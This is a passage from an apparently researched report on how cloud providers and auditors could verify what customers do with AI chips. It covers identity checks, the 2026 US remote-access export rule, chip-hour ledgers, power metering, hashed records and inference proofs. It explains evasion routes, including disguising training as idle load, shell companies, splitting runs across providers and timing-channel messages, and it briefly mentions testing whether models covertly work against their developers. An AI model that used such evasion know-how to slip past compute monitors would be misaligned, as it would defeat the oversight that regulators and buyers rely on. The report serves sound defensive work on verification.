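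Heim and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for the riskiest activities and spot checks for the rest. They also want the rules to cover companies that use their own data centers, so that a developer can't avoid the rules by calling its work internal.

A provider could voluntarily take on all four roles by writing rules on AI development into its terms of service. Verification and enforcement would be the hardest to sustain without a law, because a provider that finds a violation may have to turn away a customer, who could then go to a less careful competitor.

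### The know-your-customer proposal

Egan and Heim (2023) worked out the identity checks in more detail in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. At the time, American cloud providers had no duty to verify who a customer was before renting out advanced AI chips.

The scheme starts with a threshold for total computing operations, so that providers don't have to investigate every small customer. A provider can estimate a customer's total from the chip-hours it bills. The government would regularly review the threshold with the industry, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

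For customers above the threshold, the provider would collect identity information, look for signs of fraud and keep records. It would report customers that fit an official "high-risk" profile to the government, which could order it to deny them access. Egan and Heim propose that the US Commerce Department run the scheme.

A name and a registration number don't show who controls a customer if the registered company is a front. For large customers, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking. The provider would look for the beneficial owner (the person or organisation that ultimately owns or controls the customer) and might commission an intelligence report. Doing this for 400 customers would be expensive, but it is more realistic for the few that can afford to train a frontier model.

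Egan and Heim see cloud access as easier to control than chip exports, because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, while a chip sold abroad can't be taken back. They also argue that the scheme doesn't require sacrificing privacy, because providers already hold the usage figures. This is true of chip-hours, but the argument is less convincing for ownership checks and reports to the government, which require providers to collect and pass on more information than they need for billing.

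The scheme's main limitation for a buyer is that Egan and Heim designed it to find developers of frontier models. A threshold suited to those developers would miss all four of the invented rule-breakers. The scheme also leaves out inference, so it would not cover a customer who rents chips to run a dangerous model that someone else trained. The invented provider's promise to verify every customer would cover both smaller customers and those running inference, though its checks would probably be less thorough.

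### What governments have adopted

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, called for identity checks on foreign customers and for reports when they trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed regulations in early 2024, according to Heim and colleagues, who recommended extending the checks to domestic customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

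The duties introduced in 2026 came through export controls. A rule published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) sets conditions for licensing certain chips for export to China. One is that the company receiving the chips has rigorous know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use. The law firm Gibson Dunn argued that making chip exports depend on who later uses services running on the chips comes close to the limits of the Commerce Department's powers. In November the department went further with a rule on renting chips to companies based in China and certain other countries.

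All these measures single out customers by nationality, so they don't cover an American company that passes an identity check and then breaks the provider's rules.

### Recognising the type of job

A cloud provider learns who its customers are from identity checks, and it could learn something about what they do by classifying their workloads. This means estimating the type of job from usage data without reading the content. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results at short, regular intervals and stay busy for weeks. Inference usually needs smaller groups of machines, and the load rises and falls with users' requests. Both patterns are visible in power draw and network traffic.

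Heim and colleagues think providers could probably recognise large-scale pre-training (the first and longest stage of training a model) and large-scale inference. They also expect providers could distinguish AI from graphics and scientific computing, which sometimes use the same chips. They base these judgements on what the available data should allow, and they list resistance to evasion among the problems that still need research.

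A provider that wanted to rely on a classifier would need to know its false positive and false negative rates. It would have to test the classifier on jobs whose type it knows for certain, from customers whose other jobs were not in the classifier's training data, and repeat the test whenever it installed new hardware. A newer chip draws a different amount of power and finishes each step at a different speed, so a pattern that indicates a training run on one chip may indicate another type of job on a different chip.

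Training is legal and usually welcome, so flagging a job as training suggests a violation only if the customer declared a different use or needed permission. Power draw, like heat, doesn't distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones.

Suppose, nevertheless, that the invented provider had a classifier that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of compliant customers. These rates are assumptions for the sake of the arithmetic. Of the four violators, it flags 3.6 on average (4 × 0.9). Of the 396 compliant customers, it flags 7.9 (396 × 0.02). The share of flags that are right is

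3.6 ÷ (3.6 + 7.9) = 31%

The result is sensitive to how violators behave and where the provider looks.

| Situation | Violators flagged | Compliant customers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 customers, no evasion | 3.6 | 7.9 | 31% |
| Violators disguise their jobs, and detection falls to 50% | 2.0 | 7.9 | 20% |
| Provider checks only 60 riskier customers, including all four violators | 3.6 | 1.1 | 76% |

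The last row shows why identity checks and classification work better together. If ownership records help the provider pick out the riskier customers, the classifier has far fewer compliant ones to flag by mistake. As with an auditor's sample, this catches violators only if they are among the 60 customers picked out.

Repeated checks add to the false alarms here too. If the monthly checks were independent, about 85 of the 396 compliant customers would be falsely flagged at least once in a year. The real number would probably be lower, because the classifier would tend to flag the same unusual customers each time.

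Whether 31% is good enough depends on how the provider responds to a flag. It can ask each flagged customer for an explanation, as banks do with suspicious transactions, and eleven or twelve enquiries would be manageable. Automatically suspending every flagged account would cut off about eight innocent customers to stop three or four guilty ones.

### Resellers, shell companies and split use

Customers can hide their identity from a provider in several ways. The simplest is to rent from a reseller. The provider can require the reseller to check its own clients, but must then rely on the reseller to do this carefully, and the client may be another reseller.

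A shell company achieves the same thing by hiding its owner. One organisation could also set up several shells and keep each below the size at which the provider looks more closely. The provider's other records may reveal this. Heim and colleagues list device identifiers, time zones, language settings and login locations among the data providers collect. If five supposedly unrelated companies log in from the same few devices, one organisation probably controls them all, though a careful organisation would use separate devices for each company.

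Splitting work among providers is harder to detect, because each provider's records can be complete and correct. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 12,900 chips. A developer that rented them equally from ten providers would need about 1,290 from each, and each provider would see only a tenth of the total. Chips at different sites would exchange results more slowly, which would make the run longer or more expensive. This discourages splitting for now, but developers are getting better at training across many sites. Inference is much easier to split, since separate copies of a model can answer different users without exchanging anything.

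Only someone who sees several providers' records could add up a customer's compute use across them. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to report in a common format so that authorities can combine the reports. Egan and Heim also recommend that the US government publish guidance on what providers may share with one another under antitrust law. Without that guidance, a provider that compares customer lists with a competitor takes a legal risk to address a problem that may not be its own.

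### Encryption and the law

Technology can also prevent a provider from seeing a customer's work. Many customers encrypt their stored data with keys that only they hold, so the provider can't read it. Confidential computing also protects data while it is being processed. A provider can look inside an unprotected machine if a court orders it to or its own policy allows it, but the two measures together may prevent this even when the provider has good reason for suspicion.

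Confidential computing reduces everyday oversight less than it seems to, because it hides only the last row of the table, which providers normally don't read anyway. The provider still knows whom it bills, how many chips they rent and for how long, and can still measure power and the volume of traffic. Its access to detailed measurements from inside each machine is less certain. Heim and colleagues warn that some of these measurements could expose details of a customer's data, which gives designers of confidential systems a reason to withhold them.

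The same hardware might eventually let a provider learn more. A customer could run an agreed program inside the protected area to confirm one fact about the job, such as which model it uses, without revealing anything else. Attestation would show that the customer ran the agreed program. Heim and colleagues say this still needs technical development. It also requires the customer's consent, so a provider would have to make it a condition of renting large amounts of computing power. Otherwise, mainly customers with nothing to hide would take part.

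Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also restrict how providers handle personal data, and a provider with sites in many countries may face conflicting rules. But providers' privacy policies already allow them to share customer records with other companies to prevent fraud and market services, and with governments to answer enforceable requests. So when a provider says it can't use billing records to check compliance with its own rules, it usually could but has chosen not to.

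In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own initiative, so it usually does not apply to a provider that examines usage records under its own terms of service. If officials require or direct the search, however, a court may treat the provider as the government's agent and exclude the evidence it found. Voluntary checks therefore have one legal advantage over compulsory ones, as long as the provider decides for itself what to look for.

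### The case for providers not looking

Customers have good reasons to want a provider that can't read their data. A hospital may be processing patients' records, and an AI developer's model weights may be worth billions of dollars. The provider may also compete with the developer by building its own models.

Keeping records on customers also creates risks. SemiAnalysis found a key that gave access to every customer's usage records at one provider. If a provider collected more detail to police its customers, such a breach would expose more about them. An employee could also misuse the records, or a government could demand them for purposes the customers never agreed to.

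These arguments are strong for code, data and weights, but much weaker for the customer's identity, owners and chip-hours, most of which the provider needs to do business at all. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend keeping only the data that oversight requires, and releasing the more detailed parts only for enforcement or legal proceedings.

A provider can also benefit from not knowing what its customers do. If it has promised to suspend violators within 30 days of learning of a violation, it doesn't have to suspend anyone until it learns of one. A provider that doesn't read content in order to protect its customers may have as little on file as one that asks no questions in order to protect its revenue. The difference is whether they use the records they can check without reading customers' content.

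### Renting chips to companies based in China

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department acted to reduce the advantage cloud providers gained from not knowing about their customers. For years, American rules had restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies but had mostly not restricted renting them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that supplying computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. Data centers there rented computing power to Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

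BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to overseas data centers that rent significant amounts of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. If a data center starts serving such companies after it has received the chips, its owner or operator needs the license. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the rule aims to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

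The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the aggregate is the sum over all the chips concerned. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that the limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, which works out to about 16,000 TPP per chip.

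Chips in different data centers count together if the centers are "linked", meaning that networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves restricted companies from the rest. It is less clear whether an operator has to add up the chips of separate customers.

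Suppose the invented provider's site were in Malaysia and its four rule-breakers were unrelated Chinese companies. With 290 chips of the H100's speed, each company would have access to about 4.6 million TPP, well under the limit, but together they would have 18.6 million. The provider would need a license if the rule applies to their combined total, but not if it applies to each company separately. A company could also split its rentals among providers. A Chinese company that rented 290 such chips from each of three unconnected providers would have 13.9 million TPP in total, without any single data center exceeding the limit.

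The rule goes further on intermediaries by covering indirect access, including when a data center serves a company from another country that trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as looking through the direct customer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to need new contract terms because existing ones may not entitle them to information about their customers' clients.

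A license is necessary only if the party supplying or transferring the chips has "knowledge" of the restricted use. BIS defines that word broadly, to include awareness of a high probability of such use, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers must also ask how a foreign data center checks its customers and their owners. If the data center can't or won't answer adequately, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before proceeding. BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of these checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A provider that has no information about its customers may therefore have trouble getting chips.

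The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Data centers that already served restricted companies on a significant scale must have a license, not just a pending application, by 17 February 2027. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that the requirements start after 90 days, but that period applies only to these existing services.

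Tom's Hardware also reports that, earlier that month, Nvidia itself had told data center operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. The three kinds of obligation require a provider to know different things.

| | Invented provider's promise | Nvidia's reported demand | Commerce Department rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers concerned | all | Chinese companies | companies based in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau or an arms-embargoed country |
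| Limit | no chips before an identity check | less than half of the operator's business | 12 million aggregate TPP without a license |
| If the provider doesn't know who uses the chips | it may still have kept its promise | not reported | its suppliers may have to assume a restricted use |
| Consequence of a breach | none, unless a contract provides one | not reported | export-control enforcement; possible limits on future chips |

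Nvidia's limit is far looser than the government's. If an operator measured its business in chips, a site with 115,000 chips could rent more than 56,000 to Chinese companies and still comply with Nvidia's limit. The government's limit is about 750 chips as fast as the H100, less than 1% of the site.

The rule is worded more precisely than the voluntary promises. It names who must act and sets a number and dates, although the number is less exact than it looks because of the question of whether to add customers together. The rule requires no license for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops use to suggest products, and this exception would be difficult to check. A Chinese customer could say that its thousand chips run a shopping site, and the provider would need a reliable workload classifier or access to the customer's code to find out whether the chips were training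 a large language model instead.

The rule's legal basis could also be challenged. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate such services. BIS now claims the practice has been illegal since 2023, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable. If a court sided with the critics, suppliers would have less reason to demand customer checks, and providers would again have to decide how much to find out about their customers.

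While the rule stands, it creates better customer records at many foreign data centers than any voluntary text has required. But those records concern ownership, and only the provider, its chip suppliers and BIS see them. The rule gives a buyer renting in the same building no right to see them.

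## Checking a provider when the buyer cannot see its customers

A buyer who asks whether any customer is breaking the provider's rules will almost certainly be told no. Even a provider that knows of violators has good reasons to give the same answer as one with none, since admitting the truth could lose it the violators' business, the buyer's business and some of its reputation. The provider can also refuse to give details because it owes confidentiality to all its customers, including the buyer.

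Suppose that before asking, the buyer sees an even chance that the provider has at least one violator. A provider without violators always answers "none", and a provider with violators answers "none" 95% of the time. After hearing "none", the buyer should put the chance of a violator at

(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 49%

The provider's answer changed the buyer's estimate by one percentage point. It would be more informative if a provider with violators among its customers found it hard to give the same answer.

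One way to change the provider's incentives is to penalise it for refusing to answer, as the US rule on renting chips to Chinese companies does. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* notes that the rule doesn't currently cover data centers inside the United States. A buyer there could apply the same idea by treating a missing audit report as a breach of contract, but would still need evidence to catch a false answer.

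In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider a similar problem, in which governments want to check each other's AI development. They separate verifying that declared uses of computing power follow the rules from verifying that there are no undeclared uses. A violation at a cloud provider can go undetected in three ways. The provider may leave the customer off its list, it may list the customer but understate its use, or it may keep correct records of a customer that has lied about what it is doing.

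Researchers have proposed three kinds of design for checking such claims without exposing confidential information, but all three can miss a listed customer that lies about its purpose.

| Design | Who sees customers' details | Whom or what the buyer must trust | What else can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit that reports only a conclusion | the auditor | the auditor and the provider's list | a customer missing from the list |
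| Ledger of chip-hours | the auditor, for sampled entries | the logging system and the auditor | unlogged work too small to show up in the site's power use |
| Cryptographic commitments | a sealed checking facility | the monitoring hardware and the facility | work on chips that nobody monitors |

### An auditor who reports only a conclusion

In the simplest design, an independent auditor sees the full customer list and gives the buyer only a conclusion. For the invented provider, the conclusion might read: "We tested 211 of 400 customer files and found that the provider had verified the customer's identity in each." From these two numbers, the buyer can calculate that if four files were bad, the auditor had a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. If the auditor wrote only that the checks were effective, the buyer couldn't tell whether the auditor had read 25 files or all of them.

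The buyer and the provider should agree in advance that the auditor will release the conclusion whatever it is. Otherwise the provider could commission several audits and show the buyer only the good ones. The auditor can report a bad result without naming anyone. The buyer would learn that there is a problem from a line such as "Four exceptions, three since corrected", although at a site with only a few customers the buyer might also be able to guess who caused it.

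OpenAI accepted comparable terms in November 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which is assessing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developer's intentions. Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that.

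A cloud auditor could copy these terms, which let readers see where evidence is missing. The auditor would still need access to other companies' secrets.

The less evidence an auditor publishes, the more the buyer depends on the auditor's independence. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares a proposed market in AI auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to a more accommodating competitor. The penalties came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. The comparison suits this design because most readers can't check a rating either, but it is weaker if the buyer chooses the auditor.

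Even an independent auditor can miss a customer the provider has left off its customer list. Comparing the list with invoices helps, but a record of what every chip was doing could help more.

### A ledger of chip-hours

A complete ledger accounts for all the time that the provider's chips could have worked:

Installed chip-hours = customers' use + provider's own use + idle time + unexplained remainder

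Over two weeks, the invented site's 115,000 chips supply 38.6 million chip-hours. The four rule-breakers use about 390,000 of them, or 1%. If the provider left the rule-breakers out of an otherwise perfect ledger, their chip-hours would be unaccounted for, unless it listed them as idle time.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out a ledger of this kind for AI developers. They want developers to spend less of their computing power on making models more capable, and to prove to competitors and the public that they have done so. Their scheme has four steps:

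1. The developer logs every job with its chip-hours, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log also records the code and datasets. For inference, it records the model and the number of tokens, and usually the text itself.
2. The developer converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs into work that improves capabilities and work that doesn't. The developer also estimates how much computing power was idle.
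3. The developer publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes some projects that it classified as not improving capabilities, for example 30, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power they used.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In one example, a developer uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers, and leaves 7% idle. The idle capacity includes spare machines, machines that are down, and newly installed racks that haven't started work.

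Dean and Larsen recommend publishing the figures where a false statement has consequences, eventually in financial disclosures or under a regulation with real penalties. They expect this to encourage internal checks too, because chief executives and boards will want to be sure the figures are accurate. A publicly traded provider could do the same with its ledger.

On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) argue that the four basic steps aren't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure. They still hope to make the scheme workable, and they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

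A 6% error in a provider's ledger would put about 2.3 million chip-hours in doubt every two weeks at the invented site, about six times what the four rule-breakers use. An error that is tolerable when measuring how a whole company divides its computing power can easily hide a few customers.

### When the ledger belongs to a provider

A developer can fill in the whole log because the jobs are its own or run on its models, but a provider's records contain less information.

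| Entry | Developer's ledger | Provider's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| User | an employee or an account | the company that signed the contract |
| Chip type and hours | yes | yes |
| Model | yes, for inference | normally not |
| Code and datasets | yes, for research | normally not |
| Requests and answers | unless the customer requires that nobody keep them | normally not |
| Purpose | the developer's classification, which an auditor checks | the customer's own declaration |

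The provider could partly check the declared purpose by classifying workloads from usage data, though it would misclassify some. It could not reliably tell capabilities research from safety research, since both may involve training the same model on the same chips.

Sampling entries in proportion to computing power is more likely to find one very large violator than several small ones. If an auditor draws 30 entries this way, customers who together use 1% of the total have a 26% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰), while customers who together use 10% have a 96% chance. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the four rule-breakers, who together use 1%, the auditor would need about 300 entries. The auditor would also have to recognise the violation in the entry drawn.

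Published totals can reveal customers' secrets. If an AI developer that rents 30% of the site moves out, the total for customers' use may fall by about that much, and competitors would notice. A provider could reveal less by publishing only the unexplained remainder and letting the auditor see the rest. It couldn't publish descriptions of 30 random projects, because the projects belong to its customers.

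Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguities in such accounting create loopholes. For example, a dishonest provider could count chips that a customer has reserved but isn't using as either customer use or idle time, whichever suits it at the time. A customer may also split its work to stay below a limit. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, examine how a provider could detect this and conclude that detection is likely feasible.

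A provider's ledger, unlike a developer's, can help reveal computing power that the developer uses outside its own accounts. Dean and Larsen are especially worried that a developer might do forbidden research on such computing power. An auditor who could see both ledgers could compare the chip-hours the developer reports renting with those the provider reports supplying. To hide a rental, the two companies would have to falsify their records consistently.

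### Does the ledger cover the whole site?

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) separates two tasks for the auditor: confirming that the compute it can see matches the claimed allocation, and confirming that nobody is using hidden compute elsewhere. At a single site, the auditor can approach the second task by comparing the ledger with the site's power.

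Suppose the invented provider's ledger lists jobs that would need 180 MW, and an analyst estimates from satellite images that the site has 200 MW of IT power. The apparent gap is 20 MW. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Adding a tenth for networking and storage, which is an assumption, gives 1.4 kilowatts:

20,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts per chip ≈ 14,000 H100 chips

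The chips at the invented site use more power, so the same gap would supply about 11,500 of them. In either case, the gap is large enough for a serious training run.

But the 20 MW gap may not exist. Epoch AI's error figures give a 200 MW estimate an 80% range of about 143 to 280 MW. A ledger total of 180 MW falls within that range, as would 150 or 270 MW, so the comparison cannot show whether the provider left anything out.

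A power meter in the right place narrows the range a great deal. The table assumes the meter is accurate to within 2%.

| Evidence | Possible IT power | Power missing from a 180 MW ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite estimate of 200 MW | 143 to 280 MW | none, or up to 100 MW |
| Meter at the grid connection reading 228 MW | 179 to 204 MW | none, or up to 24 MW |
| Meter at the computer halls reading 200 MW | 196 to 204 MW | 16 to 24 MW |

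The meter at the grid connection also measures electricity used for cooling. The range in the table is based on assumed values of 1.14 to 1.25 for the site's power usage effectiveness. At 1.25, cooling would account for almost all of the apparent gap. An auditor who knows the site's actual value can remove most of this uncertainty.

With a meter at the computer halls, the auditor can be confident that the ledger omits the equivalent of 11,000 to 17,000 H100 chips. However, the estimate could still be off by 4 MW in either direction, which is more than the 2 MW that the four rule-breakers use.

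The auditor also has to trust the meter. The electricity company's bill is a useful second record because the provider doesn't write it. But it doesn't cover power from on-site turbines, so the auditor would need separate meters for those.

### Why idle chips confuse the comparison

A satellite estimate indicates how much power a site could use, while a meter measures how much it does use. If the meter reads 180 MW at a site with room for 200 MW, the 20 MW gap may come from empty racks or machines that are switched off. The provider's ledger can therefore be accurate even if the usage it records is well below the site's capacity.

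Machines that are on but waiting for work are harder to check, because they still draw some power. Suppose the provider's ledger lists busy chips with a maximum draw of 180 MW and idle chips with a maximum of 20 MW, and that idle machines draw 30% of their maximum, which is 6 MW here. If the busy chips ran at full power, the meter at an honest site would read 186 MW. A reading of 200 MW would show that the supposedly idle chips were working.

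Real jobs often draw less than the maximum. If the declared jobs average 90%, they draw 162 MW.

| The "idle" chips are | Declared jobs | "Idle" chips | Meter reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| really idle | 162 MW | 6 MW | 168 MW |
| secretly running at full power | 162 MW | 20 MW | 182 MW |

An auditor who expected 186 MW would see 182 MW and suspect nothing, even though every supposedly idle chip was running a hidden job. To catch this, the auditor must know how much power each declared job should draw. Baker and colleagues list this kind of modelling as an unsolved problem.

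The auditor could also read each chip's usage data to see how busy it is, but a dishonest provider might alter the data. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note that today's AI chips produce little usage data that an outsider can trust. They are exploring whether measurements based on computation could show how busy a chip is without relying on that data.

### Records that the provider can't rewrite

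A ledger is also only as reliable as its protection against later changes. A cryptographic commitment lets a provider fix a record today and reveal it later. The term does not refer to a promise about conduct. The provider adds random data to the record, computes a hash of the result (the same kind of fingerprint that attestation uses for software), and gives the inspector only the hash. The inspector can't learn anything useful about the record from the hash, but can use it to detect any later change once the provider reveals the record.

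Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is the origin of much of the work on using such records to verify AI training. Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind, and the paper asks how governments could check that nobody is secretly training a large model. Shavit's design has three parts:

- Software built into each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
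- The developer keeps enough information about each training run, such as the data and settings, to show an inspector how it produced those weights.
- Inspectors track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody can assemble a large untracked stock.

An inspector then examines a random sample of chips and asks the developer to account for the fingerprints on them. The inspector can repeat selected parts of the training to check that the declared run produces the fingerprinted weights. A large run uses so many chips that even a small sample is likely to include some of them.

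Even if a rule-breaker has used only 290 of the invented site's chips, an inspector who samples 1% of the site's chips has a 95% chance of picking at least one of those 290 (1 − 0.99²⁹⁰). But Shavit was concerned with a developer that answers for its own chips. At a cloud provider, the customer holds the training records and may have deleted them and left before the inspector arrives. The provider would have to require customers to keep their records and answer questions about them, even after they stop renting.

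Later designs let an inspector check the content of a record without reading it. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the data center operator keeps the original records and the inspector holds only signed hashes of them. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must enter the matching records into a secure computer system. The system checks the records and releases only an answer in an agreed format. For a rented cluster, that answer could be as short as "the records match the declared job". Because the checks are automated, the inspector can sample far more records than a human auditor could.

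The buyer still has to trust that the monitoring devices recorded everything and that the secure system works as described. A hash proves that nobody has changed a record since the provider hashed it, but the record may have been false from the start, so the designs also include re-running some of the work or measuring it independently.

Signed records can also become less reliable as cryptography ages. thezvi's *AI #197* reports that in early December 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and five other companies urged a rapid move to methods that can withstand quantum computers. If someone learned to forge a chip's signature, an inspector could no longer trust old logs kept by the provider. Hashes the inspector had already received would be more reliable, because the provider couldn't replace them.

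### Six ways to check the same claim

Baker and colleagues combine these ideas with sensors and human sources. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. A government that used several would be better protected if one failed.

| Layer | How it would work | Limit for a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | the buyer can test only its own machines |
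| Network taps | devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | instruments such as power meters check that the declared jobs add up to the site's total | probably needs a separate trusted cluster to re-run jobs |
| Whistleblower programmes | staff report violations confidentially | depends on how many staff know and how loyal they are |
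| Interviews | inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | agencies use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | not available to a private buyer |

The verification layers that rely on people need the least preparation. A buyer could ask a provider to protect employees who report violations and give them a confidential way to reach the auditor. A salesperson may know that a customer's stated business makes no sense long before any sensor detects something unusual.

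For a working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and outlined plausible solutions to every practical problem they identified. But they say that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them. Until research advances substantially, a determined operator could probably get around the layers that rely on hardware.

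The paper's limited scope is another difficulty for a buyer. Baker and colleagues consider work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and each of their hypothetical rule-breakers uses 290 chips. The paper deliberately leaves out smaller users to avoid intruding on small-scale work.

### Prototypes and designs from 2026

Several projects have since developed individual layers further. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes network taps on every wire between a cluster and the outside world. The taps hash everything that enters or leaves, and an auditor can later demand that the matching data be examined in a facility that protects its privacy. This is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. A separate gateway device would block less obvious routes, such as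 messages hidden in the timing of data packets.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Running one at a cloud provider could cost much more, because someone would have to store the traffic of 400 customers in case an auditor asked for it. Much of that traffic is encrypted with keys that only the customers hold, so the provider could return the right data but be unable to explain it. Customers who chose the provider because it keeps no copies would also object to the storage.

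The taps don't help with a data center the auditor doesn't know about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft describing a similar system, leaves unknown data centers out of scope and suggests that the solutions are more political than technical. A more ordinary risk for a buyer is that the provider opens its main site to inspection and puts a sensitive customer in another building.

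Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a sensor outside the chip to record 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. The sensor, a Rogowski coil, measures the electric current in the cable it surrounds. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the permitted activities, idling and inference, so it needed no examples of cheating. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained training, including training that the operator had disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated hidden training with inference, continuous monitoring detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

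Kimpson observed one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If each of the invented site's 115,000 chips produced false alarms at that rate, the auditor would face more than 300,000 a day. The real rate is very uncertain, because this estimate rests on a single false alarm. An auditor could ignore alarms from single chips and look for groups of chips that raise them together, since large training runs occupy many chips at once, but this method would need its own test.

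The recording of permitted work is a more serious weakness. If the recording lacks idle time, the monitor raises an alarm for nearly all idling, so the omission is easy to notice. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can classify training as normal and raise no alarm. An independent inspector would therefore have to supervise the recording.

The prototype also treats all training as forbidden, but most cloud customers are allowed to train whatever they like within the provider's rules. It would suit a section of the site that the provider rents out for inference only. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against relying mainly on such checks. Verifying that training stays within agreed limits is harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

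### The cost of mathematical proof

An outsider could use mathematical proofs to verify which model produced an answer, without relying on sensors. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). The operator first commits to a model's weights, which takes about 39 minutes, and can then prove that this model generated a specific answer. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is about 19 megabytes, and the verifier can check it in about 17 seconds.

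Producing the proofs takes about 72 times as much work per chip as running the model normally. A provider that proved every answer would need far more chips for the proofs than for serving customers. Proving one random answer in a thousand after the fact would add only about 7% (72 ÷ 1,000) to the normal work, but would make rare cheating harder to catch. Anthropic warns that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the working code may not match in every detail.

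Other designs prove less or check only parts of a calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to the intermediate values of a calculation, and the verifier asks to see some of them. The verifier must know the model's structure, which some customers keep secret. *TensorCommitments* (2026) claims an overhead of less than 1% for the operator and about 0.1% for the verifier, low enough to check every answer. These percentages come from a different protocol and different tests, so they aren't directly comparable with FlashProve's.

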